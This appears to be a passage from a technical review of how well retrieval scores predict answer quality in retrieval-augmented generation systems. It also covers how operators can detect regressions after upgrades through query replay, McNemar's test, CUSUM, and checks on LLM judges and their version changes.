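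The closest case is an upgrade to the language model behind Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi evaluated 4,326 Google searches in two rounds, in October 2025 with Gemini 2 and in February 2026 with Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the results, and the last row is derived from them.

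| AI Overviews | Gemini 2 (%) | Gemini 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 91 |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37 | 56 |
| All answers that were both correct and supported | 54 | 40 |

Users received more correct answers after the upgrade but could verify fewer of them from the links.

Google called the study flawed, arguing that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also used its own AI model to judge the answers. Some errors clearly came after a successful search. In one, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, and then told the user there was no record of his induction. But Oumi didn't score the search separately, so its figures can't show whether the new model used the retrieved pages less or Google linked to less suitable ones.

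## Studies of whether retrieval scores predict answer quality

The audits of public chatbots scored answers but not searches. Studies that score both can test whether search scores predict answer scores. Developers would benefit if they did, because scoring searches takes far less work than generating and grading thousands of answers. Most of these studies report a correlation, *r*, which is 1 if two scores rise together in a straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

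### Counting the facts an answer needs

The best evidence that retrieval scores are useful comes from the experimental study *Beyond Relevance*. It uses nuggets, the separate facts that human assessors expect a good answer to contain. Testers can count how many nuggets the retrieved documents cover, and how many appear in the answer with a citation to a document that contains them.

The researchers combined each of five retrievers with one of two rerankers or no reranker, which gave 15 search systems. They connected these to four pipelines, all using a 70B Llama model and limited to 50 documents. The task in one benchmark, NeuCLIR24, is to write reports on 19 topics from more than 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian.

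Their main retrieval measure, α-nDCG, gives more credit to nuggets near the top of the ranking and less to nuggets that an earlier document already covered. They compared it with ordinary nDCG, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top, even if those documents repeat each other. The table shows how well each measure predicted the share of nuggets that the reports included.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, 15 systems | α-nDCG, single topics | Relevance nDCG, single topics |
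|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with the original query | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Adds two queries of its own | 0.49 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Writes ten queries | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Searches repeatedly to fill gaps | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

For the simplest pipeline, systems that retrieved more of the nuggets clearly tended to produce fuller reports. The other three correlations do not exceed about 0.51, the threshold for statistical significance with only 15 systems.

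On single topics, relevance nDCG barely predicted how complete a report would be. It did better on a second benchmark of 55 short questions, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.35, against 0.32 to 0.44 for α-nDCG, which counts nuggets. This is probably because one good document can often answer a short question. When the researchers compared whole systems using the simplest pipeline, relevance nDCG had a slightly higher correlation (0.85) than α-nDCG (0.81).

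The pipeline that searched repeatedly covered 49.0% of the nuggets both with BM25 alone, the weakest search system, and with one of the stronger ones. The researchers suggest that the language model adapts its queries to whichever retriever it has.

Retrieval still matters greatly for systems that search repeatedly. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents found gold evidence and others did not. Agents that found it answered 73.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 2.2% for agents that did not. This study scored what each agent found during its own search, whereas *Beyond Relevance* scored each retriever separately, before the pipeline had written any queries. A retriever's score on the user's original question can therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will find, even though the agent's success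 depends largely on what it finds.

A better retriever can also help these agents. *AgentIR* (2026) describes a retriever that uses the agent's reasoning as well as its query. The retriever raised one agent's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus by 17.6 points, to 66.3%. But *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found on the same benchmark that agents often retrieve the right documents and then fail to open or use them.

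### Answers lost on the way to the prompt

A system can also lose retrieved text when it fits the passages into the prompt. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) proposes a measure called answer-in-context, which is 1 if a correct answer appears word for word in the final prompt and 0 otherwise.

Bala tested answer-in-context on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, using a 3B generator and at most 160 tokens of evidence. Answer-in-context had a correlation of 0.50 with answer F1, compared with 0.31 for recall in the top five documents. In a larger set of runs, recall alone explained 8.5% of the variation in F1, and adding answer-in-context raised this to 25.7%.

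In 7,739 of these cases, the search found every gold document, so recall was perfect. The answer was still missing from the prompt in 27% of them. The average F1 score was 0.20 in that 27% and 0.61 in the rest. A minority of the 27% were not real losses, because the prompt contained the answer in different words.

Some of this correlation is inevitable, since a generator that mostly copies from its prompt can't copy an answer that isn't there. Bala therefore also changed the packing method, which chooses the text for the prompt. On another set of multi-step questions, one method included more of the gold documents but did not include the answer more often, and F1 stayed about the same. On HotpotQA, the share of prompts containing the answer was 24 percentage points lower with a compression program that deleted individual words than with Bala's own packing method, and F1 was 0.125 lower.

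The 27% figure depends heavily on the prompt being only 160 tokens long. That is a fifth of one default chunk in OpenAI's file search, so most commercial systems probably lose fewer answers this way. But the agent that Meng and colleagues tested had a similar problem when it received only the start of each document.

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) likewise found that the best predictor of accuracy was whether a passage still contained the answer after a system reformatted or condensed it. But accuracy fell less than answer retention did, because the generator could sometimes answer from memory or from another document.

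### Penalising distracting passages

Even when the prompt contains the answer, the other passages in it can affect whether the model answers correctly. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, gave six models one relevant passage and four distracting ones from Natural Questions. Llama 70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly when the other passages were only weakly distracting and 83.5% when they were highly distracting. The other five models lost between 5 and 9 points. The usual retrieval measures would give both sets the same score.

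Trappolini and colleagues propose a measure called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain). Like the distracting effect, it starts from the probability that the model answers when it sees a passage alone. UDCG counts this probability as positive if the passage contains the answer and as negative if it doesn't. Call the result *u*. For *k* passages, the score is

UDCG = σ( (sum of positive *u*)/*k* + γ × (sum of negative *u*)/*k* )

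The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The constant γ sets how much distraction counts, and the researchers use 1/3.

Suppose a search returns three passages. One contains the answer and has a *u* of 0.9, one is highly distracting (−0.9), and one is nearly harmless (−0.1).

1. The positive part is 0.9/3 = 0.300.
2. The negative part is 1/3 × (−1.0)/3 = −0.111.
3. The score is σ(0.189) = 0.547.

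If a second nearly harmless passage replaced the highly distracting one, the score would rise to σ(0.278) = 0.569, while precision would stay at 1/3. The rise looks small partly because the score can only range from about 0.42 to 0.73 when γ is 1/3.

To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues gave each model ten different sets of five passages for the same question. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers, and checked how closely each retrieval measure reproduced that ranking. Averaged over six models and five datasets, the rank correlation was 0.54 for nDCG, 0.58 for plain precision and 0.64 for UDCG. UDCG's correlation is about 18% higher than nDCG's, not the 36% that the researchers report as the average gain.

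Precision predicted answer quality better than nDCG, even though it ignores the order of the passages. nDCG is designed for a human reader who pays less attention further down the list, while a language model receives the whole list at once. A version of UDCG with a separate weight for each position did only slightly better than the simple version.

All these correlations are partly due to the test's design, because an answer counted as correct only if at least one of the passages was relevant. UDCG also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

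The same experiment shows that ranking passages perfectly by relevance does not minimise wrong answers. The researchers chose five passages per question from the top 25, always putting relevant ones first. When they filled the remaining places in the retriever's order, Llama 70B gave wrong answers to 9.5% of questions. When they instead used *u* to choose among the relevant passages and to fill the remaining places with the least distracting ones, the rate fell to 3.0%. Correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, and most of the drop in wrong answers came from the model abstaining on questions it had previously answered wrongly.

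### When relevance and accuracy move in opposite directions

In *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026) found that models can answer less accurately with top search results than with random passages. They followed the random-passage experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, using newer models and 2,889 questions. Every prompt contained the gold passage and four others, either random or from the top of the search results. Phi-4 answered 91.4% of questions correctly with random passages and 87.0% with retrieved ones. The corresponding figures for Qwen-2.5-7B were 88.2% and 80.3%.

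They then measured how well the retriever's relevance scores predicted which prompt would lead to the right answer. On a scale from −1 to 1, the result was −0.525 for Phi-4 and −0.551 for Qwen. But they calculated these figures only from the questions where one prompt led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one, 244 for Phi-4 and 414 for Qwen. On the other 92% and 86% of questions, the choice of passages made no difference to whether the answer was right.

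Retrieved passages always scored higher on relevance than random ones, so the figure only reflects how often each type won. For Phi-4, retrieved passages won on 58 questions and random ones on 186, and (58 − 186)/244 = −0.525. Dividing by all 2,889 questions instead would give −0.04. The gold passage was in every prompt, so the test doesn't measure whether relevance scores help find it.

Hua and colleagues propose a measure that needs no labelled data: how much a passage increases the model's confidence in its answer. On the same selected questions, the best version of this measure scored 0.320 for Phi-4 and 0.377 for Qwen. It picked the better prompt about two-thirds of the time.

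Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report a negative relationship in *Less is More for RAG*. They compared seven ways of ordering or filtering the same five BM25 results for 2,724 questions, using Qwen2.5-7B. Their own method drops passages that don't make the generator more certain. The table shows three of the seven.

| Method | nDCG, 1 passage | F1, 1 passage | nDCG, up to 5 | F1, up to 5 |
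|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order | 0.052 | 0.176 | 0.082 | 0.230 |
| Standard reranker | 0.092 | 0.221 | 0.101 | 0.230 |
| Dropping unhelpful passages | 0.042 | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.268 |

When there was room for only one passage, the reranker improved both nDCG and F1. When there was room for all five, it changed only their order, so nDCG rose and F1 stayed the same. The filtering method had the lowest nDCG and the highest F1, in part because nDCG gives no credit for leaving out a bad passage.

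The correlation between nDCG and F1 depends on which methods are included. Across all seven, the rank correlation is 0.11 with one passage and −0.54 with up to five passages. Without the two versions of the filtering method, the one-passage correlation is 0.90. The correlation with up to five passages stays negative, but the remaining five methods differ in F1 by less than 0.004, so their order means little. These results therefore show that nDCG is a poor guide to filtering, but they don't show that it misleads teams choosing a single passage.

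*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) found small positive correlations between nDCG and the usefulness of the retrieved text, which became smaller as the prompt held more passages.

### What the scores count

Recall can be measured in different ways, and the choice can affect how closely it tracks answer quality. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested a French-language system for business questions at the telecommunications company Orange. Two people rated its answers to 96 questions from 1 to 5. When any passage from the right document counted as a success, recall had a correlation of 0.05 with their ratings. When Brabant instead counted the share of the needed words that the search returned, the correlation was 0.35. Some documents were thousands of words long, so a search could easily find the right document but return the wrong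 part of it.

*ANN Search* (2026) uses recall in yet another sense, to mean the share of the truly closest passages that a fast, approximate search finds. Large systems often use this kind of search. Lowering recall from 100% to 40% barely changed answer quality on three datasets. The passages that replaced the closest ones were almost as close to the query, so they may often have been just as useful. This doesn't mean that a system can miss 60% of its gold passages without harm.

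Whether retrieval scores predict answer quality depends just as much on which answer score is used. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.01) between nDCG and faithfulness across many configurations of a RAG system. The choice of embedding model mattered most for nDCG, while rewriting the query and having a model check the evidence or draft mattered most for faithfulness. One configuration scored 0.860 on nDCG and 0.739 on faithfulness, and another scored lower on nDCG (0.840) but much higher on faithfulness (0.911).

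These results don't show that retrieval has no effect on correctness, which faithfulness doesn't measure.

*Beyond Relevance* reports a similar contrast in a test with videos. Across ten search systems, α-nDCG correlated at 0.65 with the factual accuracy of the generated articles but at −0.58 with how many of the expected facts they covered. The researchers suggest that the model already had information about the events and used the videos mainly to check its facts. Coverage ranged only from 86.6% to 90.9%, so the negative correlation reflects small differences. By contrast, *MKG-RAG-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5 with text and images from a structured database and found that answer quality closely followed retrieval quality.

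The right measure may also depend on the generator. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) define a passage's utility as the model's accuracy with the passage minus its accuracy without it. A relevant passage has no utility if the model already answers correctly without it or can't interpret it. Each of the four models tested did best with the passages that had helped it, and passages chosen by human annotators were often second best. The first result is partly circular, because the researchers had selected those passages by checking that the model answered correctly with them. The second suggests that human relevance labels remain a reasonable default for a team that may change its generator.

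### Comparing questions, systems and upgrades

A measure can predict which questions a system will answer well without distinguishing good retrievers from bad ones. Claim recall, one of the automatic measures Brabant tested, had a correlation of nearly 0.7 with the human ratings. Brabant suspects that the correlation is this high partly because claim recall also reflects how easy each question is. A measure of question difficulty alone would correlate with the ratings too, but it would give every retriever the same score. Brabant therefore recommends testing at least two systems on the same questions.

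The single-topic correlations in *Beyond Relevance* have a similar weakness, because they combine differences between topics with differences between search systems. The 15-system comparison removes the differences between topics by averaging each system's scores over all the topics. But a high correlation between averages doesn't guarantee that a particular upgrade will help. The table shows four of the 15 systems with the simplest pipeline. PLAID-X and LSR are two of the retrievers.

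| Search system | α-nDCG | Nuggets covered in the report |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.349 | 0.449 |
| PLAID-X | 0.446 | 0.504 |
| PLAID-X with reranker | 0.634 | 0.583 |
| LSR with the same reranker | 0.720 | 0.568 |

The correlation across these four rows is 0.94. Yet the fourth system's retrieval score is 0.086 higher than the third's, and its reports cover slightly fewer nuggets. The 0.015 drop in coverage, measured on 19 topics, could easily be due to chance, but the expected improvement did not appear.

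The full set of 15 systems shows the same pattern. The four with the lowest α-nDCG are the three that use BM25 and the one that uses PLAID-X without a reranker. Without them, the correlation between α-nDCG and coverage falls from 0.81 to −0.14. For nDCG based on nuggets, which doesn't penalise repetition, it falls from 0.88 to 0.25. With only 11 systems left, neither lower figure is distinguishable from zero. The retrieval scores therefore separated poor search systems from good ones but did not reliably rank the good ones. A team can learn a lot from these scores when replacing a weak retriever, but it also needs to compare the answers when choosing between two strong ones.

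## How monitoring can detect the change in a running system

To compare answers before and after a change, an operator needs a log of each query that includes the passages as they appeared in the prompt, the full prompt, the answer, and the versions of the index, embedding model, reranker and generator. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, notes that RAG systems need separate checks of retrieval and generation, and this log supplies the data for both.

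Ren's medical app has half of this record. Its guideline passages come in numbered bundles, and each passage has an identifier computed from its text, so Ren can reconstruct exactly what any version could have retrieved. But no query leaves the user's device, which protects patients' privacy but means Ren can monitor the app only with test questions.

Researchers have tested parts of the procedure that a full log makes possible, mostly on benchmark questions. Much of the rest is still only recommended practice.

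### Replaying old queries

Before an upgrade, the operator can send the same logged queries through the old and new versions and compare the answers. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, tested this on a system whose index grew from one part of a web collection to seven, while the generator, the prompt and the number of passages stayed the same.

Language models often answer the same question differently when asked again, so Ning had each version answer 400 questions from Natural Questions twice. An LLM judge found that answers from different versions disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, while two answers from the same version disagreed 10.9% of the time. The larger index therefore accounted for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement. An operator who collected only one answer per version would have attributed all 21 points to the larger index.

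Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because, in 800 comparisons, 46 answers stopped matching the reference and 34 started to match it. Another 155 changed from one non-matching answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. When asked about Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the system named the *Devastator* both times with the small index and the *Executor*, a different ship, both times with the large one. Other changes were improvements, so a changed answer is worth checking but doesn't prove harm.

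Ning recommends this audit for every release that affects retrieval, but tested it only on this expansion. On TriviaQA, the excess disagreement was just 2.1 points.

A replay shows that answers changed but not which component changed them. To find out, the operator can repeat the replay with fixed passages. Suppose a company replaces its retriever and generator together, and accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. If it saved the passages from both retrievers, it can run each generator on each set and compare the accuracy.

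| Invented accuracy | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Old retriever's passages | 80% | 74% |
| New retriever's passages | 82% | 75% |

Both generators did better with the new passages, but the new generator did worse than the old one with either set. The company should keep the new retriever and go back to the old generator.

Ren used fixed passages to choose between two generators of the same size. Gemma 3n contradicted the passages or added unsupported claims in 6.3–6.7% of its answers to 2,989 questions, about twice as often as Gemma 4. Both models received the same gold passages, so retrieval can't explain the gap. Testing with fixed passages is only approximate for agentic systems, which choose their own searches.

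After an upgrade to the embedding model, queries embedded by the new model can't properly search an index built with the old one, because the two models assign different numbers to the same text. This mismatch is sometimes called embedding drift. Embedding every document again fixes it but is slow and expensive for a large collection. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trained a small converter that translates new queries into the old model's numbers. The converter recovered 95–99% of the retrieval performance of a fully rebuilt index. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that reusing the old index this way only postpones the rebuild. An operator who uses a converter therefore needs two replays, one when installing it and another when switching to the new index.

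### Distinguishing a real loss from chance

Because both versions answer the same queries, the operator can use McNemar's test, which considers only the answers that changed between right and wrong. As *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains, queries on which both versions are right or both are wrong don't enter into it. If *b* answers became wrong and *c* became right, the statistic, in the form that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives, is

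χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the upgrade made no difference, a changed answer would be as likely to have improved as to have worsened, and χ² would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose that in a replay of 1,000 queries, 60 answers become wrong and 35 become right. The statistic is 25²/95 = 6.6, and chance alone would produce a value this large about 1% of the time. The upgrade has probably lowered accuracy, by about 2.5 percentage points.

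Now suppose the operator replays only 200 queries and sees the same rates, with 12 answers becoming wrong and 7 becoming right. Accuracy again falls by 2.5 points, but the statistic is 5²/19 = 1.3 (*p* = 0.25). An exact version of the test, which is more reliable for such small counts, gives *p* = 0.36. This result is inconclusive, so it is not evidence that the upgrade is safe.

The random variation that Ning measured changes some answers for the better and others for the worse, which makes a real loss harder to detect. Pairing the answers still reduces the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that McNemar's test typically needed less than half as many questions as a formula that ignores the pairing.

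Even 1,000 queries may be too few to detect rare harms. If an upgrade causes a harmful answer on one query in 500, a random sample of 200 has a 67% chance of missing the harm, and a sample of 1,000 still has a 14% chance. Even three new harmful answers with none removed would not be statistically significant, because they give a statistic of 3²/3 = 3, which is below the threshold.

A person should therefore read every new answer flagged as harmful instead of waiting for a statistically significant result, though some will be false alarms. When Ren had a second model recheck answers that a judge had labelled dangerous, the only one from the app's own generator was standard first aid advice for a choking child.

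### Fixed test sets

Ordinary traffic contains few harmful or unanswerable questions, so the operator also needs fixed sets of such questions, plus answerable ones and ones on which the documents conflict. Reusing the same questions keeps a change in what users ask from being mistaken for a change in the system.

The operator should report results for each set separately, so that a gain on one can't hide a loss on another. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong LLM judge checked 30% of the answers, but one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same amount of checking.

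Each set also needs its own definition of success. Monitoring should count unnecessary abstentions on the answerable set. The harmful set should include harmless questions on similar subjects, to reveal excessive refusal. For conflicting documents, the score should measure whether the answer handles the disagreement properly. The same report should include retrieval scores, preferably ones that count how many of the facts needed for an answer were retrieved.

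The labels also need updating. If staff delete a document, an answerable question may become unanswerable, and a system that then starts abstaining on it is behaving correctly.

Tracking more measures also produces more false alarms. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, an operator should expect one apparent change on average, even if the system has not changed. A simple safeguard is to repeat any comparison that shows a change, using new questions.

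### Gradual change in live traffic

A fixed set of test questions can't represent everything users will ask, so the operator should also track how often the live system abstains, refuses or reports that its sources disagree. Measuring these rates doesn't require reference answers, but each rate can change for several reasons. Abstention may rise because retrieval has got worse, or because users have started asking about a product that the documents don't cover.

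Running the fixed sets every day, both with live search and with saved passages, narrows down the cause. If the scores change with saved passages, the generator, the prompt or the judge has changed. If they change only with live search, the retriever or the documents have changed. If neither score changes, the most likely cause is a change in the users' questions.

Sometimes the supplier replaces the generator without notice. *You've Changed* (2025) describes how to detect this by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing simple features of the output, such as word counts. A standard statistical test on these features could distinguish the language models in the study, but it can't show whether a replacement model is better.

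Small changes are hard to see in noisy daily figures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods from change-point detection, a branch of statistics that tries to detect a shift quickly without too many false alarms. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − μ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is today's rate and μ is the normal rate. The allowance *k* is usually half the smallest change worth detecting. The sum starts at zero, grows when the rate is above μ + *k*, and shrinks towards zero when the rate is below that level. The operator investigates when the sum exceeds a threshold *h*.

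Suppose a judge grades 200 answers a day and normally finds 10% wrong. To detect a rise to 12%, the operator sets *k* at 1 percentage point and *h* at 9.

| Invented example | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers (%) | 11.0 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 12.5 |

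The alarm comes on day 8, although no single day's rate exceeds 16.4%, which is three standard deviations above normal for 200 answers. After a lasting rise to 12%, CUSUM with these settings takes about nine days on average to raise an alarm, while waiting for a day above 16.4% takes about four weeks. Each method produces roughly one false alarm a year. Lowering *h* would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

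CUSUM is well established in quality control but newer in this field. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses it to find the point in a single answer where a model starts making things up. This does not show that CUSUM can monitor a RAG system over months.

An ordinary significance test raises too many false alarms if the operator repeats it whenever a new result arrives, because each repetition is another chance for one. Li ran a test this way at the 5% level on data in which nothing had changed, and it raised an alarm in 75% of the runs.

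### Monitoring in the field

Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, report on more than six months of live monitoring at the American retailer Target. The system covers product recommendations, offers and search results, not answers written by a language model, but the monitoring problem is similar. A language model scores a sample of the recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours.

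The monitor led staff to two confirmed defects. One was a calculation error that overall click rates might not have revealed, because it affected only a small group of rarely viewed products. The other put an adult horror paperback among the recommendations for a children's board book. In an offline test of new algorithms for those recommendations, the share of low-scoring pairs fell from 41.6% to 9.8%. In a separate review, experts considered 98 of 116 alerts worth acting on.

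Nesen and colleagues chose the thresholds for their drift alarms by judgement and have not tested how quickly the alarms respond or how often they are false. Their check for slow decline warns if the average score of the past 7 days is at least one point below that of the past 30. In a steady decline, however, the 30-day average falls too. The midpoints of the two periods are only 11.5 days apart, so a loss of two points a month would produce a gap of about 0.8 and never trigger this check. A separate check on the share of low scores might still catch the decline. CUSUM avoids the problem by comparing scores with a fixed mean, μ.

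Operators also commonly rely on users' complaints. *SuSi-RAG* (2026) describes an assistant for equipment maintenance that ran for eight months on a Bosch production line. Users flagged 529 of its 10,664 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of those were wrong, which is 3.75% of all answers. Nobody checked the other 10,135. If 5% of them were also wrong, the true error rate would be 8.5%. Users are unlikely to flag a confidently worded error that they believe, so an operator should also have experts review a random sample of unflagged answers.

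### Why cheap signals fail

Ren tested whether similarity scores could be used to predict when retrieval would do harm, and found no usable cutoff. A cutoff would have been convenient because every search already produces these scores, and the system could have answered without the passages when harm was likely.

The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage scores higher than a randomly chosen irrelevant one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Similarity scores reached an AUC of 0.72 on the Kenyan cases. The strictest cutoff Ren tried kept 11% of the passages. Fewer than half of those had complete and specific content, and the cutoff discarded about three-quarters of all the passages with such content.

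Predicting whether retrieval would help or harm the answer was even harder, with an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. This result comes from 300 queries and one model (Gemma 3n, not the app's final generator), so it may not hold elsewhere. Switching retrieval off for exactly the queries it harmed would have raised key-fact recall from 0.297 to 0.354, so a signal that identified those queries could improve answers.

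Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, studied the same problem on a much larger scale, with two generators, two retrievers and three sets of questions. They compared each prediction with the measured benefit, or how much better the answer was with retrieval than without.

| What the predictor uses | Correlation with actual benefit |
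|---|---|
| Question wording and word statistics | about 0 to 0.1 |
| Spread and level of retrieval scores | about 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Question and passages, after training | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| Generator's internal state, after training | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both answers, after training | 0.45 to 0.89 |

Retrieval scores were weak predictors, as in Ren's results. Predictors did much better when they had information about how the generator would respond, but the best one required the system to write both answers first. The trained predictors also needed 24,000 questions with reference answers, which few operators have for their own documents.

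Good predictions brought modest gains over always using retrieval. With Falcon3 10B and BM25, the predictor that used the generator's internal state raised the average LLM-judge score from 0.477 to 0.501 on Natural Questions and from 0.764 to 0.782 on TriviaQA. These gains were about 30% of what perfect choices would have achieved. On HotpotQA the gain was only 0.005. Selective retrieval generally helped less with a stronger retriever, probably because such a retriever returns fewer bad passages. Dado and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 10 billion parameters.

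Other convenient signals have similar weaknesses. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracked the quality of a model's answers over long conversations without retrieval. A consistency measure rose for a while as accuracy was falling, and fell only long after most of the accuracy had gone. Much of the loss came in the first 20 turns, before a drift detector had any period of normal behaviour to compare with. An operator who starts monitoring after a bad upgrade has the same problem, because the bad behaviour becomes the baseline.

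*LatentAudit* (2026) had more success by reading the generator's internal activity, which separated faithful from unfaithful answers with an AUC of about 0.91 to 0.95. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and a faithful answer can still be wrong.

### When the judge is wrong

Most of these methods depend on an LLM judge, so the operator has to check the judge's decisions against human ones. Ren compared five candidate judges with physicians' decisions on whether answers met particular criteria, using 6,853 examples. The table shows three of these judges, plus a baseline that always marks a criterion as met.

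| Judge | Overall agreement (%) | Agreement when met (%) | Agreement when not met (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6 | 84.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 81.9 |

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but missed more than half of the failures. GPT-5 found most of them but also rejected many answers that the physicians had accepted. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b as the best balance.

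Errors of this size make real changes look smaller. If the share of unmet criteria rose by 10 points and each judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rise would be about 4 points with Llama-4 Maverick as the judge and about 5 with either of the other two models. An operator who set alarm thresholds as if the judge were perfect would react too late.

A judge that works for one task may also fail at another. gpt-oss-120b did not pass Ren's checks for detecting unsupported claims because it counted refusals and omissions as hallucinations. Ren therefore used a specialised detector to flag suspicious answers and GPT-5 to sort them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt measured this way, Qwen3.5-397B with the most detailed prompt had the lowest error rate, at 0.97%.

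Ren then tried to estimate how many errors the detector had missed. Ren had GPT-5 check 50 unflagged answers from each combination, then applied the resulting error rate to all the unflagged answers. The estimate for the same Qwen combination was 96.0%, the highest of the nine. Its answers were long and contained medically sound details that were not in the three passages, and GPT-5 counted these as unsupported.

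Ren concludes that the estimate measured length more than faithfulness. The 96% figure isn't simply a mistake, because a strict definition counts even true additions as unfaithful, but it is a poor guide to harm. If an operator installed a generator that writes longer answers, the faithfulness score could fall sharply without any increase in false statements.

Brabant's study at Orange gives another reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. Four automatic measures of faithfulness or hallucination correlated only weakly with people's ratings of the answers. This is to be expected, because the measures don't use the correct answer.

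### When the judge changes

Suppliers update judges as well as generators. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three judges on research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each. A dashboard showing only the average score would have shown a moderate shift, even though the judge had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. The new Mistral still worked on code, so an operator has to test a judge on its own material.

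Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over, with a remedy for each fault. If all the scores have shifted but still rank the answers in the same order, the operator can recalibrate them. If the order has changed, the operator should rescore the old answers with the new judge. If most scores have collapsed to one value, the operator should not use the new judge.

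A supplier may also change a judge without notice. Li detects this with anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already graded. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Changes to the RAG system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human grades changes, the judge must have changed.

Li's alarm works like a series of bets that the judge has changed.

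1. The total starts at 1.
2. Each new anchor score multiplies the total by 1 + λ*d*. Here *d* is how far the gap has moved from its usual value in the suspected direction, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results.
3. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is 1, so the total has no tendency to grow.
4. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the operator looks. With several criteria or directions, the threshold has to be higher.

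If the anchors raise an alarm before the main monitor does, or soon after, the operator should suspect the judge. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the system itself has probably changed. Li tested this with a real judge change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, and the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. After a change to a stricter grading prompt, it identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. Page–Hinkley, a method closely related to CUSUM, detected the Gemini version change only 8% of the time when set to limit false alarms, so CUSUM may also miss small shifts. None of these tests used RAG answers, although the method doesn't depend on where the answers come from.

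### From an alarm to a passage

Once an alarm appears to be real, the operator has to find what went wrong. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for supercomputer users that does part of this automatically. It checks whether the retrieved passages were sufficient and, separately, whether the collection contained the needed information. The operator can then refer missing documentation to the people who write it and failed searches to engineers.

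Across 2,174 live exchanges, the system assigned a cause of failure to 1,295 and left 309 unexplained. On 150 exchanges that experts had reviewed, it agreed with them on 108 at first and on 123 after the team revised the system's rules. On conversations not used in that revision, agreement rose from 67% to 77%, so about one diagnosis in four was still wrong. The team had tested proposed repairs offline but had not yet added the generated documentation to the live system.

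When the search returned enough information but the answer was still wrong, the operator can test how individual passages affected the answer. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) removes one passage from the prompt, replaces it with an unhelpful one on a similar topic, or adds a second copy, and then measures what changes. The paper tested this on 200 HotpotQA questions with Qwen-3 8B, choosing where possible a useful passage that the model had cited. Removing the passage lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 28.5%, replacing it lowered accuracy to 27.0%, and duplicating it made no difference. GPT-5.2 showed a similar pattern on 100 questions, with accuracy falling from 69% to 48% after removal.

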